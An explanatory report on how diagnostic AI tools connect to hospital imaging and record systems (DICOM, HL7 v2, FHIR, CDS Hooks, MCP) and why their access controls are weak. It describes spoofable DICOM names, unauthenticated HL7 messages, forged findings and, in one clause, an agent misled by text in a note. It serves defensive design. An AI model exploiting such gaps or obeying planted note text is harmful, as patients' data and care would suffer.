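# Access control for diagnostic AI tools connected to clinical systems

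## How does a diagnostic AI tool connect to hospital systems?

A diagnostic AI tool is software that takes in a patient's scans, test results or notes and returns a finding, such as a suspected bleed in the brain or the volume of a liver. To be useful in daily practice, it has to get its inputs from the hospital's computer systems and put its output where a clinician will see it. The main systems are the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores medical images; the electronic health record (EHR), which holds notes, results and prescriptions; and the radiology information system (RIS), which manages orders, schedules and reports for the imaging department. These systems often come from different manufacturers and exchange data through shared standards. In radiology, DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images, carries the images and the scanner's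 list of scheduled patients, while HL7, a family of standards for clinical messages and records, carries the orders and reports (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2022, *Current State of Community Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*).

Image analysis is the best-known use of AI in radiology, but there are many others. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides a radiology department's work into nine stages, from ordering a test to following up with the patient, and finds that most research covers the later stages, where AI reads images or drafts reports. One deployment in the review analysed 266,029 outpatient imaging orders, a task that comes before any scan. A tool that analyses orders needs different data from one that looks for fractures, and usually connects to the hospital by a different route.

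One example is a fictional tool that flags suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, on chest CT scans. The condition can kill quickly, so radiologists want to read the flagged scans first.

### From the scanner to the AI tool and back

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department suspects a clot and orders a chest CT. The order reaches the RIS, an entry appears on the scanner's worklist, and a technologist scans the patient. What happens next varies. *Integration and Implementation Strategies for AI Algorithm Deployment with Smart Routing Rules* (Erdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement at Mayo Clinic in Florida, where the scanner sends its images to a DICOM router, a program that forwards images according to rules. The router sends one copy to the PACS and another to the servers that run the AI, so no one has to request the analysis for each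 patient.

The router's rules also determine how much data the AI tool receives. The router forwards examinations whose descriptions match a list. It can block all studies from one imaging device, and it can hold back a large series of thin slices if the algorithm works only on thick ones. Erdal and colleagues recommend this to reduce the load on the network and storage. It also protects privacy, since a tool cannot leak a series it never received.

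The tool returns its results to the router as DICOM files. These can include secondary captures, which are new images with the finding marked on them, and structured reports, which hold coded findings and measurements that other programs can read. The router forwards these files to the radiologists' viewers. Some tools also write to other parts of the record. *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* describes a system that measured the liver and spleen on CT, inserted the measurements into the radiology report and sent its own image series to the PACS.

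An urgent finding can also change the order in which radiologists read scans. In the Mayo arrangement, the router turns the structured report into an HL7 v2 message, a text format that dates from 1987, and sends it to an interface engine, software that receives, translates and forwards messages between hospital systems. The sample message that Erdal and colleagues print identifies the patient by number, name and date of birth, and the scan by its accession number, which ties an examination to its order. The finding takes up two short fields, one for priority (high) and one for detection (positive).

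At Mayo, the hospital sends data to the tool. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that writes detailed specifications, or "profiles", for combining existing standards, designed a scheme in which the tool fetches the images itself. Under IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020), a requesting system, such as the PACS, a router or the scanner, creates a work item that specifies the analysis wanted, the images to use and where to store the results. A task manager assigns the item to an AI tool, or lets suitable tools claim it. The tool then fetches the images from the archive, runs its model, stores the results and marks the item complete.

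A tool that fetches its own images needs the right to retrieve them from the archive, whereas a tool that receives copies does not. An archive that lets a tool retrieve one study may well let it retrieve others. The requester names a destination for the results, but the tool may store them elsewhere if it has no network access to that destination or has not been configured to use it. The requester can then look in the completed item to find out where they went. IHE also describes an optional safeguard, in which results wait in a temporary store until a human reviewer has checked them, but leaves open how a hospital would identify the algorithms that need such checking.

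IHE published AIW-I for trial implementation, so it shows how a hospital could connect its tools but is not evidence of how most hospitals do. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) still includes it in a reporting workflow with AI. Even products that support a profile can fail to connect. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* traces many failures to vendors who implement a profile only partly or configure it inconsistently.

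A radiologist can also start the exchange. In *A general-purpose AI assistant embedded in an open-source radiology information system* (2023), Purkayastha, Isaac and colleagues describe a service they built that runs when the radiologist opens the study list to work on a study. The viewer sends the image in a web request, and the service returns the coordinates of boxes to draw around suspicious regions. If the radiologist moves a box, the service also receives the correction and uses it to retrain the model.

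The connection also depends on where the model runs. Gupta and colleagues found in 2022 that most hospitals still kept their PACS on site, while many AI vendors ran their models in the cloud. In that arrangement, the scan goes out to the cloud, and the finding comes back through a vendor's program inside the hospital or through a proxy server that works across the firewall.

### Routes for messages, records and agents

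A DICOM router is of little use to tools that work on laboratory values, notes or medication lists. The oldest alternative is the HL7 v2 message. When a laboratory files a result or a ward admits a patient, the relevant hospital system sends a message, and the interface engine can pass a copy to the AI tool. The tool receives whatever fields the message contains.

A newer route is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a web-based standard that divides the record into units such as a patient, an observation or a prescription. A program can request these units one by one or in bulk. The program may be an app that a clinician opens from inside the EHR, usually for the patient whose record is open, or a background service that runs without a user, such as one that checks every new blood result overnight.

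With CDS Hooks, a standard for decision support, the EHR calls an outside service at set points in the clinician's work, such as when the clinician signs an order. The EHR sends details of the situation, and the service returns "cards" with advice, a suggested action or a link to an app. The clinician can ignore the cards.

The most recent route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents can reach tools and data. Agents are language-model systems that decide for themselves which tools or data requests to use. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a page on a US government site, describes MCP as a layer on top of FHIR through which an agent could read records, search them and propose changes. In one of its examples, an agent drafts an order that a human must sign.

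| Route | Who starts the exchange | What the tool reads | What the tool can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM copy from a router | The router, by rule, after the scan | The series that the rules let through | Marked images, structured reports and, through an HL7 v2 message, a reading priority |
| DICOM work item | The PACS, router, scanner or another requester; the tool then fetches the images | The images and documents that the item names, and more if the archive allows it | Results in the archive and the status of the item |
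| HL7 v2 through an interface engine | The hospital system where an event occurs | The fields in the message | A message with a result or a priority |
| FHIR app | The clinician who opens it | Parts of the record, usually one patient's | New or changed entries, if the hospital grants that right |
| FHIR background service | The service itself, on a schedule or after an event | Parts of the record, often for many patients | New or changed entries, if the hospital grants that right |
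| CDS Hooks | The EHR, at a set point in the clinician's work | What the EHR sends, plus any records it lets the service look up | Cards with advice or suggested actions |
| Agent using MCP | A user or an event; the agent then chooses each request | Whatever the connected tools can reach | Anything from nothing at all to direct changes, depending on the tools |

When a router or an interface engine sends the data, the hospital uses routing rules to decide in advance what leaves. A background service or an agent requests data itself, so the hospital can only decide which requests to answer and has to rely on permissions, rather than routing rules, to limit what leaves.

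### Identity, permission and record

Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. A clinician might type a password and confirm the login on a phone, while a program might use a cryptographic certificate. Authorization means then deciding what that person or program may read, write or do. A hospital can be certain which program is connecting and still give it access to far too much data.

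Many web systems, including FHIR servers, record the outcome of that decision in an access token, a short-lived credential that the program presents with each request. Like a hotel key card, the token gives access to certain resources for a limited time, and in the simplest case it works for anyone who holds it.

A program also needs an identity that the hospital can give permissions to. A service account is an identity that only programs use. If three programs share one service account, each has the permissions of all three, and the log doesn't show which one acted. Much of the official vocabulary is written for human users. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that a "subject" can be a person, device, piece of software or service, but restricts the word to natural persons in the guidelines it accompanies.

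An audit trail records who did what to which data, and when, so that someone can reconstruct events later. IHE strongly recommends that every system in its AI workflow keep an audit trail and that the machines authenticate one another. Under its scheme, the AI tool also enters its own name in the completed work item. This helps identify which algorithm produced a result, though the tool's own entry is weaker evidence than a log that the archive keeps.

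Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access their task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry covers "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", which can include an AI tool that acts for a doctor.

AI-specific access control means controls that treat the AI tool as a separate actor, limit it to its task, separate reading from writing, and record whom it acted for. This is a working definition because no standard defines the term, although most of its parts are familiar from elsewhere. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes a project on how to distinguish agents from humans in access systems, grant agents their rights, link them to the users they act for, and log what they did. The split between reading and writing appears in *Understanding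 AI Standards in Health IT*, which advises hospitals and vendors to specify whether an AI system may only read data or may also create, update or suggest changes.

The NIST paper is mostly a list of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable". Their suggested use cases come from general business (office work, security and software development), and none is clinical. The least-privilege question is their hardest, but it does not arise for every medical tool. An image-analysis tool with one fixed job does the same thing with every scan, so a hospital can write down in advance what access it needs.

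### What the pulmonary-embolism tool needs

To do its work, the fictional tool has to read three things:

- the relevant CT series, meaning the images of the chest in which a clot would show;
- the order, which tells it what examination the doctor asked for and why;
- an identifier, such as the accession number, to match the result to the right scan.

The tool has to write a result for that one scan and, if it detects a possible clot, a request to move the scan up the reading queue.

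The tool does not need the rest of the archive, other patients' notes or the right to sign reports. An AIW-I work item can also include the patient's weight, ethnic group, admitting diagnoses and earlier studies, but this tool does not need them. Some other tools do need such information. For example, one that tracks the growth of a lung nodule must see the older scans.

The tool may not even need the patient's identity. IHE says many AI analyses can run without protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable health data. A gateway inside the hospital could remove the identifying details, send the images out under a substitute number and put the result back into the correct record. In the simplest arrangement IHE describes, the model receives only the grid of pixels and returns a single value. The gateway then holds the link between number and patient, so the hospital has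 to protect the gateway instead.

IHE advises designers to limit access to clinical content that is not relevant to the task, but its profile does not cover how to do so. Someone at the hospital or the vendor therefore has to turn the list of what the tool needs into access settings.

### What can go wrong

NIST's 2020 practice guide *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* groups the risks to an image archive under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI tool, the corresponding harms are disclosure of data, false or altered findings, and loss of service.

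How much data an intruder could expose depends on how the tool gets its scans. Someone who takes over the pulmonary-embolism tool can see the chest scans that the router sends it. If the tool's account can also search the archive, the intruder may see every patient's scans. NIST mentions fraud and identity theft among the consequences for patients.

A false or altered finding can harm a patient without any data leaving the hospital. A forged positive result moves one scan forward and makes other patients wait. A forged negative may be worse, because IHE gives a very confident negative result as a possible reason to lower a scan's priority. A patient with a clot could then wait longer than if the hospital had no AI tool. These delays can also happen without an intruder, if a correct result is attached to the wrong patient's scan.

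Loss of service is often the mildest of the three when it affects only the AI tool. Radiologists go back to reading scans in the usual order, and little harm follows as long as they know the tool has stopped. If they don't know, they may take the absence of a flag for a negative result. The greater danger is to the systems around the tool. A faulty tool can overload the archive with requests, and NIST warns that attackers can use one compromised component to reach the rest of the hospital's infrastructure. If the PACS goes down, doctors lose timely access to images, including those of patients whose scans the tool never handled.

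## Why were the interfaces built without controls for AI?

Hospitals exchanged scans and test results electronically for decades before they had diagnostic AI tools to connect. The designers of DICOM and HL7 v2 left access control to the hospital and to the software at each end of a connection. Later versions added security features, but vendors and hospitals did not have to use them. FHIR has a much better system of permissions, but its designers were mainly thinking of apps with a clinician or patient at the screen.

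### A network that everyone trusted

In 1985, the American College of Radiology and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a US trade body, published the first version of the imaging standard, which did not use a network. According to Bidgood and Horii (1992), it specified a hardware link for sending images directly from one device to another. Access was hardly a problem because someone had to connect the devices by cable. Version 3.0, the first called DICOM, carried images over networks, where many more machines could reach an archive.

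The designers did not replace the protection the cable had given. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Security and DICOM*, evidently from 1999, the consultant Herman Oosterwijk wrote that DICOM "has no security mechanism". Most vendors let only systems with known names connect to an archive, but an intruder could use one of those names. Oosterwijk expected encryption within months but thought access control rules were very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

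That second forecast still holds. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the standard, does not set an access control policy. It gives systems ways to exchange the information such a policy would need, but leaves the policy itself to them. NEMA also expects each system to secure its own environment before it tries to communicate securely with others. When two systems agree to exchange images, each trusts the other to protect the data it receives. For an AI tool, that trust covers everything the tool does with a scan after receiving it.

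HL7 v2, from 1987, has a similar history. The introduction to version 2.9, quoted on the wiki of HL7, the organisation behind the standard, describes it as "largely silent" on authentication and confidentiality, which the sending and receiving applications are supposed to provide. The standard also does not define audit trails or enforce a hospital's access policies. The introduction's wording has not changed since version 2.5. HL7 offered some general security guidance with versions 2.2 and 2.3, so its members had evidently thought about the problem but regarded it as someone else's responsibility.

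These standards assume that applications are secure and leave protection to them, but hospitals relied on the network instead. Tripwire's *HL7 Data Interfaces in Medical Environments* reports that hospitals typically encrypt HL7 messages only when the data goes over the internet or to another site, because many people still believe that internal networks are safe. A vendor that runs its AI model in the cloud undermines this reliance on the network by permanently connecting it to outside computers.

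### Security as an option

*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) dates DICOM's first rules for Transport Layer Security (TLS) to early 2000. TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic to websites, and it also lets two machines verify each other's identity if both have certificates. Until 2004, however, a radiologist's workstation had no standard way to pass its user's identity to the archive, so the archive could control access by machine but not by person.

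According to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), DICOM now supports passwords and several kinds of signed token, but it doesn't require vendors to build them in or hospitals to switch them on. HL7 v2 gained a field for user credentials in version 2.6 and has no other security features. Of the healthcare systems that Brüggemann and colleagues found exposed to the internet, 94.4% did not support encryption, although systems left open by mistake are probably less well maintained than most.

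An optional feature spreads slowly when both ends of a connection need it. If a hospital makes its archive accept only connections encrypted with TLS, every scanner without TLS can no longer connect to it. Eichelberg and colleagues cite one workaround, a gateway from 1999 that accepted ordinary DICOM connections and passed the data on through TLS. But a hospital has to buy and maintain a gateway, and the unprotected connection already works.

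### Permissions for apps with a user

FHIR's designers could draw on web security, and FHIR servers usually control access through SMART on FHIR. This is a profile of OAuth 2.0, a web standard that gives a program limited access through a token instead of a user's password. The token carries scopes, which state the kinds of record the program may read or write. Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019), a blog post by Grahame Grieve, one of FHIR's creators, explains that scopes let a user authorize an app but were never meant to manage what the user may see. They can't give the app any access that the user lacks.

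This works well if there is a user. The hospital has already decided which records a doctor may open, and the app gets some or all of that access.

The designers were comfortable with giving apps broad access. The page on scopes in version 2.0 of HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* describes such access as "consistent with current common practices" and gives interface engines as its example. The same sentence appears in HL7's earlier *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* and in the later version 2.2.0, *SMART App Launch*. The comparison is loose, because an interface engine handles many kinds of message to connect the hospital's systems, whereas an app may come from an outside company and do one small task.

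The sentence shows that HL7 took the habits of older hospital systems as its baseline and saw no need to break with them. It does not show that HL7 wanted every app to have broad access. In the same sentence, HL7 adds that the user's own privileges also limit the app. On the same page, it advises developers to request only the scopes they need, and version 2.0 introduced narrower ones, such as a scope for laboratory results alone.

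SMART also has scopes for programs that run without a user. HL7's example is an alert engine that monitors every laboratory observation in a health system, and an AI tool that looks for early signs of sepsis could work the same way. Such a program has no doctor whose privileges could limit it, so the hospital has to set a policy for it on the server. HL7 acknowledges that neither SMART nor the core of FHIR provides a way to model such policies.

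HL7 has occasionally discussed a standard for the part of access control that a background AI tool depends on most. According to Grieve, vendors are mostly uninterested, because a standard would intrude too far into the design of their systems and is too hard to get perfect. Each vendor therefore builds this part in its own way.

Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data*, by Eugene Vestel, argues that FHIR's permissions date from a time when the client was an application with a human behind it. They determine who may read a record, but not whether the reader may keep a copy, send it to another company's model or train on it. The article also promotes a software layer to address the problem, so some of its urgency is marketing, but HL7's own account of scopes supports the distinction between access and later use. For instance, the radiology assistant that Purkayastha and colleagues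 built uses radiologists' corrections to retrain its model. A scope could allow or refuse such a tool access to an image, but it can't specify whether the tool may use the data for retraining.

### One patient, or every patient the doctor can see?

The developers of CDS Hooks argued openly about how much access an automated service should have. A service that the EHR calls may need more of the record than the EHR sent. It then needs a token, and someone has to decide what the token covers.

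A service's access token could cover the whole patient population, the patients whom the current user may see, or only the patient whose record is open. In December 2016, kpshek (2016), a developer at the records company Cerner, ruled out the first option in *docs*, a discussion thread on the standard's security. The developer said that a service should have the same privileges as the practitioner using it, and had checked this with two physicians at Cerner. Tokens for background services did not fit because they involve no user and cover every patient. The developer thought it would be safer to limit the token to the current patient as well. Each service should also have its own identifier, so that the EHR could log which service had made each request.

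The draft specification in *docs / PR #72 Define security model* (kpshek, 2017) therefore limited the token to the service, the user and the patient. Isaac Vetter, of the records company Epic, objected to the patient limit, arguing that a service acting for the user should have the user's level of access. Vetter gave no clinical example, but a service that checks a newborn's treatment, for instance, may need to look at the mother's record. The argument for the patient limit is that most advice concerns one patient, and a stolen token would then expose only one record. Vetter's view prevailed, and by the May 2018 ballot the text listed only the service and the user.

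Speed also shaped the design, because a CDS Hooks service should answer in about half a second to avoid keeping the clinician waiting. Josh Mandel, another contributor, noted in December 2016 that if the EHR sends the token directly, security depends entirely on the service's web certificate. The EHR could instead send a code that the service would exchange for a token after proving its identity. Vetter considered the extra step far too slow, and the EHR now sends the token with its request.

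Some reviewers in 2018 wanted looser rules. In *docs / Issue #251 May 2018 Ballot Comment 45*, bvdh (2018), writing for Philips Healthcare, asked why the limits on the token had to be mandatory. The working group voted 12–0 to keep the requirement, because otherwise authorization would be left to the service's discretion. In response to a related comment, *docs / Issue #250 May 2018 Ballot Comment 44* (bvdh, 2018), the group made the EHR responsible for enforcing the user's limits because no other party reasonably could.

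In *docs / Issue #326 May 2018 Ballot Comment 120*, kensaku-kawamoto (2018), from the University of Utah, objected that SMART scopes were too broad. A service that needed only a patient's gender and blood pressure might also receive the patient's name, address and results for sexually transmitted diseases, possibly in breach of the US rule that disclosures be limited to the minimum necessary. The group agreed, by 25 votes to none with one abstention, that the problem extended beyond CDS Hooks and passed it on. John Moehrke, a contributor who specialises in security, replied that the SMART developers had postponed changes to scopes until after their first full version. He added that scopes should not be the only control, since the server holding the records can enforce further rules.

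Another proposal would have let services use SMART's method for background programs, which many servers already supported. The group rejected this one 12–0 as well, according to HL7's *Change auth mechanism from JWT token to "SMART backend services"*. Its reply mentioned speed, compatibility with earlier versions, and the records of a VIP patient. A service with access to the whole system could show a clinician information from such a record even if the clinician isn't allowed to open it.

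The current version of HL7's *CDS Hooks* requires the EHR to limit the token to the service and the current user. The token covers a single patient only if the EHR grants patient-level scopes. HL7's sample token lasts 300 seconds and has user-level scopes for patient details and observations, so it would give access to those records for every patient the clinician may see. A hospital can restrict access further by granting patient-level scopes, or by sending selected data with the request, which HL7 calls prefetch, and providing no token. HL7's draft of version 3.0 keeps the limit to service and user, and HL7's *Change Log* lists no change to it.

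The developers did think hard about limiting automated services, but the VIP example shows they were worried that a clinician might see too much. A limit based on the user does little to stop the service itself from accessing too much data, especially if the user is a senior doctor with access to most of the hospital's records.

The developers also put off the case in which no clinician is involved. In 2016, kpshek expected services that respond to new data to need a different security model, and left that for a separate discussion. In practice, the same service may need access both with and without a clinician involved. To make advice faster, the athenahealth *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide* recommends that services fetch anything missing from the prefetched data through the company's regular interfaces, preferably the night before the appointment. At that point, no clinician has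 opened the record and no user-limited token exists, so the service presumably needs standing access of its own.

### Why the available controls stay off

Even where a standard offers good controls, hospitals have practical reasons not to use them. Scanners are expensive and stay in service for many years. Eichelberg and colleagues note that security methods can become obsolete within a device's lifetime, so its protection has to change while it is in use. UC San Diego says in a news release about HL7 that the people who connect ageing equipment often have little or no security training.

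Certificates also create a risk because they expire. If nobody renews one in time, two devices may stop communicating, possibly during a patient's treatment. Brüggemann and colleagues, who are security researchers, suggest that encryption inside a hospital may not be worth this risk. They don't extend that suggestion to systems reachable from the internet.

Cost also played a part. *HL7 v2 MITM* (Grieve, 2020), a discussion among standards developers, began with an attack that altered results on their way from a blood gas analyser to the EHR. Moehrke preferred to defend against this by having both machines prove their identity with certificates. Grieve called this "rather theoretical" for a bedside testing device, which has barely any screen for managing certificates, and worried about requirements that would cost manufacturers and buyers money without a clear benefit. Moehrke disagreed,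 having just set up automatic certificates on a web camera with no screen at all. Grieve then asked whether manufacturers of bedside devices did this, and nobody could say.

Both objections to certificates are weak for AI tools. An AI server is an ordinary computer that can renew its certificates automatically, and losing its connection is usually far less disruptive than losing the connection between a scanner and the archive.

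Hospitals also have to allow for emergencies. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to approve access to the record, so it makes sense to give emergency staff wide access in advance and review its use later. HL7 v2 offers little help with that review because it has no messages for tracking exceptions, such as those an emergency physician makes. A decision-support service that receives the current user's access also gets any extra access the hospital gave that user for emergencies, even when the service is only checking a dose.

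Lack of money is another reason. Brüggemann and colleagues describe healthcare security as chronically underfunded, and healthcare's specialised protocols as harder to secure than mainstream technology. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Eichelberg and colleagues, found that certificates for identifying individual systems were "not a priority" in hospitals. Even where hospitals use separate networks, security may not be the reason. In the 2020 discussion, Elliot Silver said that hospitals typically keep imaging on its own part of the network, but generally to manage bandwidth.

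The easiest way to install an AI tool is therefore to treat it like something the hospital already has. At Mayo Clinic in Florida, the DICOM router sends images to the AI servers as it would to any other destination. On a FHIR server, the equivalent shortcut is a service account, perhaps one that other programs already use. Vestel points out that if a log shows only a shared account, a compliance officer can't determine which agent read a record or for which patient. The standards don't require this approach. From the beginning, the CDS Hooks developers wanted a separate identifier for every service.

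### Is an AI tool just one more client?

Some of this history suggests that AI needs no special controls. On this view, an AI tool is another client, like a scanner or a scheduling app, and hospitals should use the controls they already have. NEMA allows for DICOM "users" that are organisations or pieces of equipment. SMART has scopes for programs that run without a user, and a FHIR server can give each program its own identity and policy. Brüggemann and colleagues think DICOM's own features could, in theory, make it safe even over the internet. But hospitals don't use these features and much software lacks them, and new controls for AI could easily go unused and unsupported too.

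US regulators are also inclined to treat AI as an ordinary client in how they define legal terms. National Law Review reports that a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, would extend the terms "access" and "use" to automated systems, including AI agents. The proposal is about making health information available to these systems and doesn't settle how a hospital should restrict them.

For a fixed image classifier, such as the tool that flags suspected pulmonary embolism, the argument is largely right. Without any new standard, a hospital can give the tool its own certificate and identity, send it only the relevant series, and let it write only results and reading priorities. The hospital still needs an agreement with the vendor about keeping scans or training on them, as it would with any outside company that received them.

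The argument is weaker for a system that chooses its own requests. Suppose a doctor asks an agent why a patient is breathless. The agent may need the heart scans, the medication list and ten years of notes, or only yesterday's blood test. The hospital can't know in advance, so it has to permit all of these or risk blocking something the agent needs. A patient-level scope would still keep the agent out of other people's records. Within that patient's record, however, the server can't distinguish a useful request from a pointless one or from one prompted by misleading text in a note.

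Someone who sees an AI tool as just one more client could reply that doctors also choose what to look up, and that hospitals give them wide access and check the logs afterwards. The comparison is fair, but this approach depends on a log that shows which agent made each request and on whose behalf. It also works better for reading data than for writing it, since a wrong order may reach the patient before anyone checks the log.

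Vestel accepts that SMART scopes provide some of the necessary control, but says they can't alter what a response contains, produce an audit record that names the agent, or hold back a change until a person approves it. Existing systems can do more of this than Vestel implies. HL7 notes that a server may filter or redact its responses under its own policies, and separate client identifiers make it possible to log each service. With CDS Hooks, a clinician normally has to accept a suggestion before it takes effect. Since version 2.0, however, a service can propose "system actions", which the EHR may apply without anyone's approval.

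A tool doesn't fall into the harder category just because it uses a language model. A service built on one can run behind CDS Hooks with prefetched data and no token. Its developer then has to list the queries in advance, and the EHR selects which ones to answer. The model can't request more data, however it interprets what it receives.

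## How do DICOM and HL7 v2 decide whom to trust?

A CDS Hooks service can receive a token that limits what it may request. DICOM and HL7 v2, the older interfaces that still carry most of a hospital's scans and results, usually offer nothing comparable. A system that receives a DICOM connection or an HL7 v2 message typically checks only the name the sender gives, if it checks anything. Beyond that, it relies on the hospital's network to keep out unauthorized systems.

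### How a DICOM connection starts

Before two systems exchange images, they set up an association, in which they agree on what they will send and in what form. The network communication part of the DICOM standard (DICOM, 2026) compares this step to opening a channel on the old point-to-point interface, but any machine on the network can request an association.

To send a result to the archive, the pulmonary-embolism tool opens a network connection and sends an association request containing two names, known as Application Entity (AE) titles. The calling AE title is the tool's own name, such as PE_TOOL, and the called AE title is the name of the receiving system, such as MAIN_PACS. DICOM (2026) specifies that each title in the request is a plain text field of 16 characters.

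The request also lists the operations proposed for the connection. Each entry specifies a service and a type of data, such as storing a structured report, and the encodings the tool can use. The archive accepts or rejects each entry separately, so it can accept structured reports but reject CT images.

The archive can also reject the whole association for reasons defined in the standard, including an unrecognised calling title or a called title that isn't the archive's own. The standard makes the receiving software responsible for checking both titles, but some software doesn't check them. If the archive accepts the association, the two systems can begin exchanging data.

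The archive's reply also contains a name, but under the standard this is always a copy of the called title in the request. The reply therefore shows that something answered at the archive's address, but doesn't prove that it was the archive.

### Why an AE title is not a password

AE titles tell systems apart. The *DICOM Networking Introduction* in the documentation for DCMTK, a widely used DICOM software library, explains that the titles are usually configurable and that network administrators make sure no two systems share one. The tool's title is a setting that an administrator types in, so anyone who controls another machine can give it the same title.

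Titles are also easy to discover. Yazdanmehr (2023) notes in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* that manufacturers publish default titles in their product documentation. Brüggemann and colleagues add that some hospital directory servers disclose titles without requiring a login. Every system that legitimately connects to an archive also has to know the archive's title, so the title is unlikely to stay secret for long.

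Some archives treat the AE title as a password anyway. When Brüggemann and colleagues tried to connect to DICOM servers on the internet, 3,355 of the 3,777 failed associations were due to the researchers not giving the server's correct AE title. They regard this check as some protection but not as sufficient authentication. Many other archives don't check the title. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report by the security company TrendAI, reports that 99.56% of the exposed servers it analysed accepted connections without validating AE titles. The company found these servers through a search engine for internet-connected devices, which may favour servers that respond to anyone.

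An archive can also check the sender's network address. An address is harder to fake than a name because the archive sends its replies there. But it identifies a machine, not a program, so three AI tools on one server look the same. DICOM has optional features that can prove the identity of a machine or a user, but an archive that leaves them off can check only names and addresses.

### What each DICOM service allows

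Once the association is open, the tool can request services from the archive. The message exchange part of DICOM (2026) defines five services for images and related files. Treating each one as a separate permission helps with access control.

C-ECHO only tests whether the other system responds. C-FIND lets the tool search the archive by sending details to match, such as a patient's name. The archive checks them against every image it has on record and returns a result for each match. A tool with this permission can collect patient names and examination details from much of the hospital without retrieving any images.

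A tool can retrieve images from an archive in two ways. With C-GET, the archive returns them over the same association as the request. With C-MOVE, the archive opens a new association and sends them to the AE title the tool specifies, which may be its own or a third system's. The archive rejects a C-MOVE request if it has no record of the destination.

If an intruder uses the tool's name, C-GET sends the images straight to the intruder, while C-MOVE sends them to the address the archive has on file for the destination, so the name alone may not be enough to obtain them. This protection is accidental, and it fails if the intruder controls one of the listed destinations.

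C-STORE sends a file to another system for storage. Scanners use it to save their images, and AI tools use it to return their results.

| Service | What the tool can do with it | Main danger | Does the pulmonary-embolism tool need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-ECHO | Test the connection | Reveals that a system is there | Useful for maintenance |
| C-FIND | Search the archive | Disclosure of patient and examination details | Not if a router sends it the scans |
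| C-GET | Retrieve images over the same association | Disclosure of images | Not if a router sends it the scans |
| C-MOVE | Have the archive send images to a system it knows | Disclosure of images, possibly to a third system | Not if a router sends it the scans |
| C-STORE | Send files for storage | False or altered images and findings | Yes, to return its results |

The standard includes a "not authorized" response for every service in the table except C-ECHO, but the archive's maker decides when the archive sends it. Orthanc, an open-source imaging server, lets a hospital switch each service on or off for each system it knows. Its documentation gives the example of a CT scanner that is allowed only to store images. The same settings would suit the pulmonary-embolism tool.

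Orthanc's defaults are looser. Unknown systems can't search or move images, but they can store them. In Orthanc (2017), a discussion of this behaviour, developer Sébastien Jodogne explained that the aim was to keep configuration as simple as possible for basic uses. Jodogne then added options to refuse images from unknown systems and to check network addresses. The defaults make it easy to connect a new scanner, but they leave a hospital that never changes them with an archive that accepts images from any system.

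On-off switches also work poorly for a tool that needs only some old scans. A lung-nodule tool must find a patient's earlier CTs, but permission to search lets it search the whole catalogue. Some archives can be more precise, such as the older open-source one described in dcm4che's *Configuration of Study Permissions (Role Based Access Control)*, which has permissions for individual studies. It has separate permissions for querying, reading, adding to and deleting a study, and it can distinguish between the system that requests a retrieval and the system that receives the images.

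The archive determines which permissions apply from either the user's login details in the association request or its own settings for the calling system. If it uses its own settings, even detailed permissions may depend on a name that anyone can type.

### How a system accepts an HL7 v2 message

An HL7 v2 message is made up of lines of text called segments, which are divided into fields by vertical bars. In a message that reports a suspected clot, the header segment names the sending application and facility and the intended receiver. Other segments identify the patient and the order and give the finding. Whoever writes the message fills in every field, including the sender's name.

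HL7 v2 messages usually travel over the Minimal Lower Layer Protocol (MLLP), which marks where each message begins and ends. MLLP has no login and no equivalent of the DICOM association, in which the archive can reject an unknown system before any medical data moves. Once the network connection is open, the sender transmits the message without any prior exchange.

The receiver then returns an acknowledgement with a code showing whether it accepted the message, rejected it or ran into an error. The code doesn't prove who received the message. If an intruder's machine replaced the interface engine, it could return "accepted" and discard an urgent finding, while the sender recorded a successful delivery.

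A receiving system can check the sender's name against a list of approved senders. Brüggemann and colleagues found 917 HL7 systems on the internet, and only 14 responded in a way that suggested such a check. They conclude that an attacker could manipulate data on almost all of them. For ethical reasons, they didn't test this. Instead, they sent a harmless search for a fictional patient, which most of the systems couldn't process. A system that rejected this search as unsupported might still check who sends it a laboratory result. The conclusion is therefore an inference, though a plausible one given how HL7 v2 works.

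Version 2.6 of HL7 v2 added an optional segment for user credentials, called User Authentication Credential (UAC). It carries a Kerberos ticket or a SAML assertion, two kinds of digital proof that a user has logged in. HL7 designed it for interactive applications in which the receiver needs to know who the end user is. Because these proofs often expire quickly, HL7 does not intend the segment for programs that run without a user.

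That rules out the pulmonary-embolism tool, which starts work when a scan arrives, with nobody logged in. The segment might suit a decision-support program that a doctor is using, but it would identify the doctor and not the program. In HL7's listing for version 2.6, the messages that can carry the segment include several kinds of query, which is consistent with a person looking something up.

Brüggemann and colleagues saw no sign of the UAC segment on any of the 917 systems. Their main test message used version 2.5.1, which predates the segment, so they could have missed a system that requires it only in newer messages. But UAC would do little to protect a hospital if the receiver still accepted older messages without it.

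### Reading and writing carry different risks

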